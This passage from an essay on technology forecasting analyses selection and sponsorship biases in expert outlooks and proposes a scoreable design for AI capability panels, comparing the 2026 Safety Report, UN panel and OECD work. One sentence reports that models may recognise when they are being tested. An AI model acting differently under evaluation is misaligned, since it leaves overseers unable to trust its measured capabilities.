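A list of exciting candidates will disappoint on average, even if the panel is unbiased. Suppose that 100 technologies will all arrive in exactly ten years, and that a panel's guesses are right on average but spread evenly from one to 19 years. An outlook that includes only the technologies the panel expects within five years will list about 26 of them, and every one of those forecasts will be at least five years too early. The outlook leaves out the panel's most pessimistic guesses, which would have balanced these.

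This selection effect best explains the errors in the Horizon Reports, which chose six technologies a year from a much longer list and had no time band beyond five years. It applies less to Japan's surveys, whose panels wrote the topics before anyone estimated dates for them. In the surveys of AI researchers, the organisers chose the tasks, and the errors went in both directions, as expected without this kind of selection. This pattern suggests that selection contributes to the errors, but a proper test would need the panels' private dates for the candidates they rejected.

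Selection can also affect whose forecasts get published. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* suggests, from only one data point, that experts who choose to publish predictions may differ from those who answer a survey. In 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled experts on when machines would reach the level of an adult human. Of the 63 who answered, 17 said within 20 years, 20 said 50 years and 26 said more than 50. The poll found many cautious experts even in the early years of the field, and they may have been less likely to write books about the future.

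### Sponsorship

Companies and non-profits that benefit from a technology have paid for some outlooks. Hack Education (2017) pointed out that mindSpark Learning, which sponsored that year's Horizon Report for schools, ran workshops in robotics, virtual reality and makerspaces, all of which the report covered. It did not claim that the sponsor had influenced the choice of topics. All three had also been on the 2016 list, so mindSpark may have backed the report because the series already covered its workshop topics.

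Tichy found that experts in business were the most optimistic. Financial interests may have affected their forecasts, but people who work on a product every day may also think more about how to finish it than about who will buy it. Sponsorship can't be the main reason forecast dates are too early, because the dates in Japan's surveys were also too early and no vendor paid for those surveys.

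## How to build an AI capability panel that can be checked

An AI capability panel is a group of experts who estimate what AI systems can do now or will be able to do by given dates. Such a panel will probably repeat some of the errors of earlier panels, but its organisers can ask questions in a form that lets outsiders measure those errors. The table lists the main design choices and the case for each. "Well supported" means the past record shows both the problem and why the change would deal with it. "Plausible" means the problem is real but nobody has shown that the change helps.

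| Design choice | Case behind it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Written resolution criteria | The Horizon panels' AI forecasts look nearly right or five years early, depending on what ChatGPT counts as | Well supported |
| Probabilities for several dates instead of one year | Median dates in Japan's 1971 survey hid the many experts who answered "never" | Well supported |
| Separate questions on capability, cost and use | Researchers expected AI to handle telephone banking by 2024, but most call-centre jobs remain | Well supported |
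| A trend forecast for comparison | The 2022 tournament's median forecast did not beat trend extrapolation | Well supported |
| Anonymous rounds | Laboratory comparisons with ordinary meetings | Well supported for short-range questions |
| A fixed rule for choosing topics | AI topics in Japan's surveys fell from 14 to none, then rose to 44 | Plausible |
| A yearly search for missed technologies | Graders looked for misses in three cases and found some in all three | Plausible |
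| Grading by outsiders | Eight of the nine reviewers of the 2009 conservation scan had sat on its panel | Plausible |
| Frequent revision | Health technology forecasts and geopolitical tournaments | Plausible |
| Specialists and skilled forecasters together | The 2022 tournament | Plausible |

### Writing the questions

A resolution criterion needs a threshold, a deadline and a named source of evidence. It should also include a backup source in case the first disappears, and a rule for which one counts if they disagree, as two sources did for Mullins's graders. Criteria make it possible to grade a forecast, but there is little evidence that they make it more accurate. RAND's IQ forecast was still decades too early after Gordon and Helmer had clarified the question.

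Experts should give the chance that an event will happen by each of several dates. Someone who thinks it will never happen can then answer 0% for every date, and the organisers don't have to decide how to count an expert who names no year. The organisers should also use the same format in every survey. Otherwise a change of format could look like a change in the experts' views, given how much the format affected answers in the surveys of AI researchers.

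### Rewriting "AI, four to five years to adoption"

Suppose that a panel on university teaching meets in January 2027 and wants to repeat the Horizon panel's 2017 forecast that AI is four to five years from adoption. That would put adoption in 2031. The panel could ask these questions instead, all with a deadline of 31 December 2031:

1. **Capability.** Will a published randomised trial with at least 1,000 first-year students find that those with an AI tutor score at least as high as those in weekly classes taught by people, in an exam taken without AI?
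2. **Cost.** Will a supplier offer a system that has passed such a trial at a list price below $50 per student per year?
3. **Use.** Will at least 30% of US universities report, in an annual survey that the panel names now, that they provide an AI tutor in most first-year courses?

Without the words "taken without AI", a question about whether AI "improves results" could be answered yes or no, depending on which results were used. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes a trial in Türkiye that gave some of its nearly 1,000 secondary school students an ordinary chatbot for mathematics. They did 48% better in practice sessions than students without AI, but worse on a later test taken without it.

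Suppose the panel gives probabilities of 80%, 70% and 20%. The second can't be higher than the first, because a system has to pass the trial before its price counts. The table shows the panel's score under two outcomes. In the first, AI tutors work and are cheap, but few universities provide them. In the second, all three happen.

| Question | Probability | Slow universities | Squared gap | Fast universities | Squared gap |
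|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | Yes | 0.04 |
| Cost | 70% | Yes | 0.09 | Yes | 0.09 |
| Use | 20% | No | 0.04 | Yes | 0.64 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.06** | | **0.26** |

The second score is slightly worse than the 0.25 a panel would get by answering 50% to every question, and nearly all of the error comes from the question about use. A reader can see that the panel understood the technology but underestimated the universities. The original forecast would have been wrong in the first case and right in the second, but readers would not have known why.

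These scores are weak evidence of the panel's skill. If its probabilities were exactly right, its expected score would be 0.18, but its score on three questions could easily be 0.06 or 0.26 by luck. A useful record needs dozens of questions on subjects that don't all depend on the same development.

The panel can also give probabilities for several dates. For the question about use, suppose it gives a 5% chance by the end of 2029, 20% by 2031 and 45% by 2034. If universities reach the threshold in 2033, the three squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.0025, 0.04 and 0.3025, which average 0.115. If they reach it in 2030, the average is 0.315. A panel certain of 2031 would have answered 0%, 100% and 100%, and scored 0.33 in the first case and zero in the second.

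### Choosing topics and finding the misses

A simple rule for choosing topics could reduce the selection effect and the fashion effect. The organisers could ask at least two questions about each item on a fixed list of abilities, draw the rest at random from a public pool of suggestions, and keep every question open until it resolves. If a fixed list had required Japan's 2010 panels to cover machine vision, they would have asked about it two years before neural networks transformed the field. Nobody has tested such a rule, and it would make the set of questions duller.

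The yearly search for missed technologies should start by asking people who have not seen the panel's questions to list the year's most important AI developments. The organisers would then count how many of these the panel had asked about. In 2026 the list would probably include the use of AI to find flaws in software. The UN's scientific panel reports that Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, after they began using advanced AI models. An accuracy score alone would not show that a panel had failed to ask about this.

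Graders from outside the panel should see the question and the evidence but not the panel's probability. Two people should grade each question separately and publish any disagreements, because small judgements can change the result, as they did when Levermore scored the 2016 survey of AI researchers. Self-grading also affects which results people hear about. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) promotes his annual predictions by naming three past successes and no failures, although he publishes the full list of grades.

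### A trend line for comparison

Organisers should publish a simple forecast alongside the panel's and settle its method before the experts answer. LEAP's forecasts of METR's task lengths show why. In spring 2026 the panel expected the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% reliability to grow from 1.5 hours to about 3.5 hours by the end of the year.

The UN's scientific panel reproduces a chart in which task lengths double every 6.6 months over the longer period and every 4.6 months since October 2024. If those rates also apply at 80% reliability, eight months of growth from 1.5 hours gives:

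- 1.5 × 2^(8/6.6) ≈ 3.5 hours at the older rate
- 1.5 × 2^(8/4.6) ≈ 5.0 hours at the newer rate

The panel's forecast was almost identical to the older trend, so its deliberation seems to have added little here. The comparison also depends heavily on the choice of trend, so organisers who choose the period afterwards can make a panel look good or bad. Publishing both lines in advance would be fairer.

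Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked specialists in forecasting and AI how researchers should forecast AI progress. Fifteen of the 32 people they invited took part. The participants considered statistical methods more promising, though they also saw value in adding human judgement. A panel is most useful where no good trend exists, or where its members have reason to think the trend will break.

### Experiments on how panels work

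The best-known evidence on Delphi surveys is a review by the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). They counted studies that compared Delphi groups with other ways of combining opinions. In 12 studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than the simple average of estimates from people who had not interacted. They were less accurate in two and tied in two. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi groups were more accurate than other structured methods.

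A tally of wins doesn't show how large the advantage was. Many of the studies used students and almanac questions, and often gave participants only a summary of the group's answers without the reasons. Rowe and Wright thought a Delphi survey with real experts and fuller feedback might do better. The review is a good reason for an AI panel to use anonymous rounds rather than a committee meeting, but it is weak evidence about forecasts ten years ahead. The organisers should also publish the first-round answers, since later rounds tend to hide minority views.

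*Case Studies on Forecasting for Innovative Technologies* (Lerner and colleagues, 2015), a study of health forecasts, recommends revising forecasts frequently. But it covered only four technologies and judged early forecasts against later ones from the same organisation. It could show that forecasts go out of date, but not that people who revise more often are more accurate.

*Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) provides stronger evidence, based on more than 400,000 forecasts on nearly 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes to their forecasts. This may be because skilled people revise often, in which case requiring everyone to revise monthly might not help.

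Revising a forecast also affects its score. Suppose that a panel gives an event a 10% chance for 11 months, raises this to 95% in the twelfth, and the event then happens. The last forecast scores 0.0025, but the average score over the year is 0.74. Organisers should use the average, because readers had to plan with the earlier forecast for most of the year.

Combining specialists' forecasts with those of skilled forecasters helps most when the two groups err in opposite directions. In the 2022 tournament, both groups erred in the same direction on AI and on hydrogen. Averaging their probabilities for the four AI outcomes gives a Brier score of 0.69, about midway between their separate scores. Averaging would therefore have kept a reader who didn't know which group to trust from relying on the less accurate one, but it would not have corrected the groups' shared bias.

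Training may be a cheaper way to get some of the same benefit. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with volunteers and found that working in teams and taking a short course in probability each improved accuracy. The volunteers forecast world politics, usually less than a year ahead.

Some questions will not resolve for decades, and Gruetzemacher's participants rated checking partly unresolved forecasts among the highest research priorities. One method is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested it on questions that did resolve, and the forecasts were about as accurate as those from forecasters rewarded for accuracy. But forecasters can also score well by predicting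 a mistake that both groups make, as could have happened on AI in 2022.

Graders can also check whether a panel's revisions have a predictable direction. A panel that gives a 40% chance of an event by 2050 should be as ready to raise that figure as to lower it. If its probabilities fall year after year across many questions, the earlier ones were probably too high, and graders can see this long before 2050.

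This test needs probabilities for a fixed date. Median dates for things that haven't happened will move later even if the panel is right, because each year that passes rules out the earliest dates. The sample must also include questions that have already resolved, since leaving out the developments that have happened would make the panel look too optimistic. Both problems affect the postponements between Japan's 1992 and 1997 surveys, so they are a warning sign but not a clean test.

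### Three official bodies

Governments already support several expert assessments of AI. The table compares the main ones and lists the OECD's scenarios for 2030 separately from its indicators.

| Assessment | Dated forecasts | Probabilities | Written tests | Grading of earlier forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | A few, mostly from other groups | For some | For benchmark scores | In general terms only |
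| UN scientific panel, 2026 | None of its own | None of its own | None | This is its first report |
| OECD indicators | None | None | Descriptions of each level | Not applicable |
| OECD scenarios | Four alternatives for 2030 | None | Task lengths and indicator levels | Possible in 2030 |

The *International AI Safety Report* comes closest to making checkable forecasts. More than 100 independent experts wrote its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), with an advisory panel that includes nominees from more than 30 countries. The report cites a Forecasting Research Institute study in which experts gave a 50% chance that AI would score 55% on undergraduate-level problems from the FrontierMath benchmark by 2027, and 75% by 2030.

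The best FrontierMath score had already reached 88% in 2026, according to the UN's scientific panel. That score covers the benchmark's first three tiers, which include problems well above undergraduate level, so the score on undergraduate problems alone was probably at least as high. The experts' predicted date for reaching 75% was therefore about four years too late.

The Safety Report also extended the trend in task lengths, projecting that AI could complete software projects lasting hours by 2027–2028 and days by the end of the decade. By METR's measure, AI could complete projects lasting hours in 2026. The report acknowledges that researchers can't reliably predict when AI systems will gain particular abilities.

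Their review of the first edition finds that events were largely consistent with the rapid progress that edition had outlined. This is probably true, but a reader can't tell from this which of the earlier statements were right. Listing each dated statement from the last edition with its outcome would take a page or two.

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, whose terms run until February 2029, and must report every year (Minkara, United Nations Information Center). Its preliminary report, from July 2026, places AI capable of causal reasoning and "established governance frameworks" in the medium term, and self-improving agents in the long term. The report doesn't say how long the short, medium or long term is, so a grader could never mark these forecasts wrong.

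The short-term forecasts include mainstream adoption of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. But the Safety Report team had already called such models "background infrastructure" that millions of people used daily (Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*). This forecast resembles those in the Horizon Reports that Downes called last-minute predictions.

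The UN panel's job is to document evidence, consensus and disagreement without prescribing policy. That may explain its caution, although it could give dated probabilities within that mandate. Its members also describe the report as a broad consensus, and consensus on a single date is hard to reach. The panel could publish the median probability and the quartiles, which would show the disagreement without requiring members to agree. The General Assembly excluded military AI from the panel's scope, so somebody else would have to search for missed developments there.

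The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has built nine indicators that compare current AI with human abilities such as language, creativity and vision, each on a five-level scale (OECD). Experts rated AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale, counting a level only if AI performs reliably at it. These ratings date from November 2024 (OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*), and an OECD paper published in February 2026 still used them. The indicators are still in beta.

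A rating of current AI capabilities can be checked against evidence, but it is not a forecast. The OECD planned to begin regular updates and a monthly expert survey in 2026, and to study where breakthroughs might come. If the survey also collected experts' estimates of the chance that each indicator would rise a level by a given year, it would have most of what an AI capability panel needs. The scales would supply the fixed list of topics and the thresholds.

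*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, February 2026) describes four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It gives indicator levels for each scenario, so readers can check in 2030 which one came closest. In the fastest scenario, AI reaches level 5 on seven scales and level 4 on the two that concern physical tasks.

Hobbs and colleagues decline to give the scenarios probabilities because they consider the future too uncertain and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions. The UK government similarly says that its scenarios "are not predictions" but help officials find policies that hold up under many conditions (UK Government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*). Scenarios are a sensible way to test a policy.

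Experts who are uncertain can still give probabilities by spreading them out. Someone with no idea could assign 25% to each of the OECD's four scenarios, which would score 0.19 whichever came true. The experts knew more than that, since the levels they expected for 2030 matched the "slows" and "continues" scenarios. Without probabilities, a range from a plateau to superhuman AI can hardly be wrong, and a government can't tell how much to spend preparing for each end.

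The three bodies also overlap. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and was one of the nine experts the OECD interviewed. The Safety Report also reprints the OECD's scenarios. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent panels would be.

### Stale questions, missing questions and influence

Fixed criteria can go out of date quickly. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, according to the UN panel. The panel also warns that models may have memorised the answers to public tests or may recognise that they are being tested. The Safety Report has started publishing updates between editions because one edition a year was too slow.

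A question that AI overtakes is still useful for scoring. AI passed the threshold in the FrontierMath forecast four years early, and rewriting the question in 2026 would have hidden that. Organisers should therefore close an old question on its original terms and give its replacement a new number. They can also set several thresholds from the start, such as 50%, 75% and 95%, and prefer tests with private answers. The OECD argues that human abilities make a more stable yardstick because they change little. That is a good reason to include them, although deciding whether AI matches a human ability takes more judgement than reading a test score.

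A harder objection to answer is that scoreable questions may miss what matters. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model can score 90% on a programming benchmark and still be unable to build working software. The 1964 question about IQ tests had the same weakness.

Organisers can make a panel's forecasts more relevant by paying for better measurements. Hobbs and colleagues describe a benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations, on which expert graders rated the best AI output as good as or better than a professional's 47.6% of the time. A forecast of that share is more informative about work than a forecast of exam scores. A panel should still address questions that no test captures, such as whether AI weakens public trust. It can name judges in advance and forecast their verdict, or publish its opinion without a score.

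Forecasts may also change what they predict. AI developers can train models to do well on anything that is easy to measure, so Hobbs and colleagues expect faster progress on such abilities. A panel that makes a test famous may therefore make the scores it is forecasting rise faster.

Sealing some of the forecasts would help show how large this effect is. The organisers could choose a third of the questions at random, deposit them and the panel's answers with an outside body, and publish them only after the deadline. If the public questions resolved sooner than the sealed ones, influence would be a likely cause. This is only a plausible idea, and sealing would keep those forecasts from people who might need them. For public questions about dangers, the panel could instead give one probability if governments act and another if they don't, much as the 1964 weapons panel gave separate dates for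 a crash programme. A warning that led to action would then count as a miss only if the forecast for that case was wrong.
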